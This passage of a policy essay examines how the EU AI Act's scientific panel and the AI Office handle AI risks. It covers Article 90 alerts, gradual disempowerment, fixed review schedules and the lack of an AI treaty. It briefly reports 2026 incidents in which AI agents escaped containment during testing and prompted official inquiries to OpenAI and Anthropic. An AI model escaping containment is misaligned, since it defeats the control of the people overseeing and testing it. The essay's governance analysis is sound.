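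Under Article 90, the Commission "may" then use its powers to look into the matter, but it is not obliged to use any of them or to answer the panel publicly. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can first demand documents and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. Later steps can lead to fines or removal from the market.

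The panel had influence in its first months because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, invited it to discuss a problem that was already in the headlines. It seems to have issued no qualified alert by late November. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Virkkunen called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss the agent incidents. Panel members then contributed questions to requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to state how often their models had escaped containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

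Even for an acute danger, the law was not entirely clear. The incidents raised doubts about whether the Act applies to models that escape from testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. According to the Italian site Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Companies may well contest this in court.

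Slow harm would fit Article 90 even less easily. If benefits offices in most EU countries used the same model to recommend decisions, and officials approved almost everything it proposed, the panel could reasonably argue that the model posed a concrete risk across the EU, and could name its provider. But if the offices used ten models from ten companies, the loss of human judgement might be just as great, and no single model would be responsible. Withdrawing one model would also do little to restore skills that officials had already lost.

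The panel can still study the subject without issuing an alert. Its first areas of work include "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks", the most obvious place to study slow harm, and its members can propose other topics. But those first areas also include cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and the AI Office will need help with all three soon.

An alert for slow harm could be triggered by an indicator instead of a model, and go to a government instead of a company. For example, a law might require a ministry to investigate if its officials had changed fewer than 1% of their software's recommendations in a year. A low rate could mean the software was good or nobody was checking it, so it should lead to an inquiry, not a penalty. The ministry would also need a deadline for its answer. British ministers already have to reply to the Climate Change Committee's yearly progress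 reports.

### Regular decisions, remedies and headline numbers

Decisions made on a fixed schedule, like those that follow the ozone assessments under Article 6, happen whether or not anything has changed, while a legal trigger depends on somebody noticing that a threshold has been crossed. The EU could fairly easily create a similar schedule for AI. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The high-risk list covers several areas that matter for gradual disempowerment, including employment, access to public benefits, and the courts. Lawmakers could require the Commission to explain in each review how it had taken the UN Panel's latest findings into account.

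The main weakness is that officials might copy the previous year's answer. The EU has also delayed key duties for high-risk systems, so for some time the Commission would be reviewing a list before its main effects had begun. Still, an official would have to write the answer, and campaigners, journalists and members of parliament could ask whether it was adequate.

A panel on remedies might make such a decision easier. The Hugging Face brief reviewed what AI developers could learn from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where incident reports and independent scrutiny are routine. A similar review for slow harm could compare ways to keep officials able to work without AI, or to make a government less dependent on taxes from wages. The UN Panel could assess what each option achieves without recommending any of them.

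The ozone precedent is only partly encouraging. The chemical companies knew that limits were coming, but employers and AI developers have little reason to help experts find ways of keeping people involved unless they expect rules that require it. A remedies panel would therefore probably work better after governments had credibly committed to such rules than as a way of getting them to commit.

A memorable number might also attract attention. The coverage in July suggests that figures help a structural finding get reported, since both Reuters and The Indian Express repeated the Panel's breakdown of computing power between the United States, China and everyone else. For influence over the economy, the obvious figure to use is labour's share of national income. But if that share fell from 60% by 0.3 percentage points a year, no single year's change would make a headline, even though workers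 would have lost 6 points, a tenth of their original share, after 20 years.

Assessors could deal with this by reporting the total change since a fixed year and deciding in advance how large a fall would trigger a special review. The number would still need careful explanation because it measures income, not influence. Of these options, the fixed decision looks most useful for slow harm because it does not require a dramatic event or number, or agreement that AI is the cause.

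### The lack of a treaty

One objection is that AI, unlike ozone loss and climate change, has no treaty under which governments could make regular decisions. The closest equivalent is a convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened for signature in September 2024. It sets out broad principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law but contains no numerical limits for governments to tighten.

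A stronger treaty looks unlikely soon. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has acknowledged that the US government opposes international regulation because it fears the effect on innovation, and that President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". A treaty on developing advanced AI would achieve much less without the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies.

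This objection is more serious for acute dangers than for slow ones. A dangerous agent can attack computers in any country, so every country depends on how a few American and Chinese companies behave. Gradual disempowerment would also depend heavily on how each country's own ministries, courts and employers used AI, and a national parliament can regulate those by itself. Domestic law can require a yearly decision before the US government acts, as the British climate law did for emissions, though it cannot remove the pressure from foreign competitors that Kulveit and colleagues described.

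Treaties can also come after assessments, as the Montreal Protocol and the UN climate convention did. The lack of an AI treaty in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the reports will never inform one, though it is a better reason to expect them to have less effect in the meantime.

Governments are already discussing new institutions. Finland and Norway have led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the initiative, and the EU backs it. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. According to Uuk, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the American elections, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss it but would take time.

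The scientists' letter and Virkkunen's arguments for international action both rest on escaped agents and security incidents. A body that governments founded to deal with these might have no mandate to address slower harms, and if Downs was right that agencies outlast the alarm that created them, its first mandate would matter for decades. Governments could easily widen that mandate while they are still negotiating, for instance by requiring the body to consider each UN Panel report and reply to its findings on both slow and acute harms.
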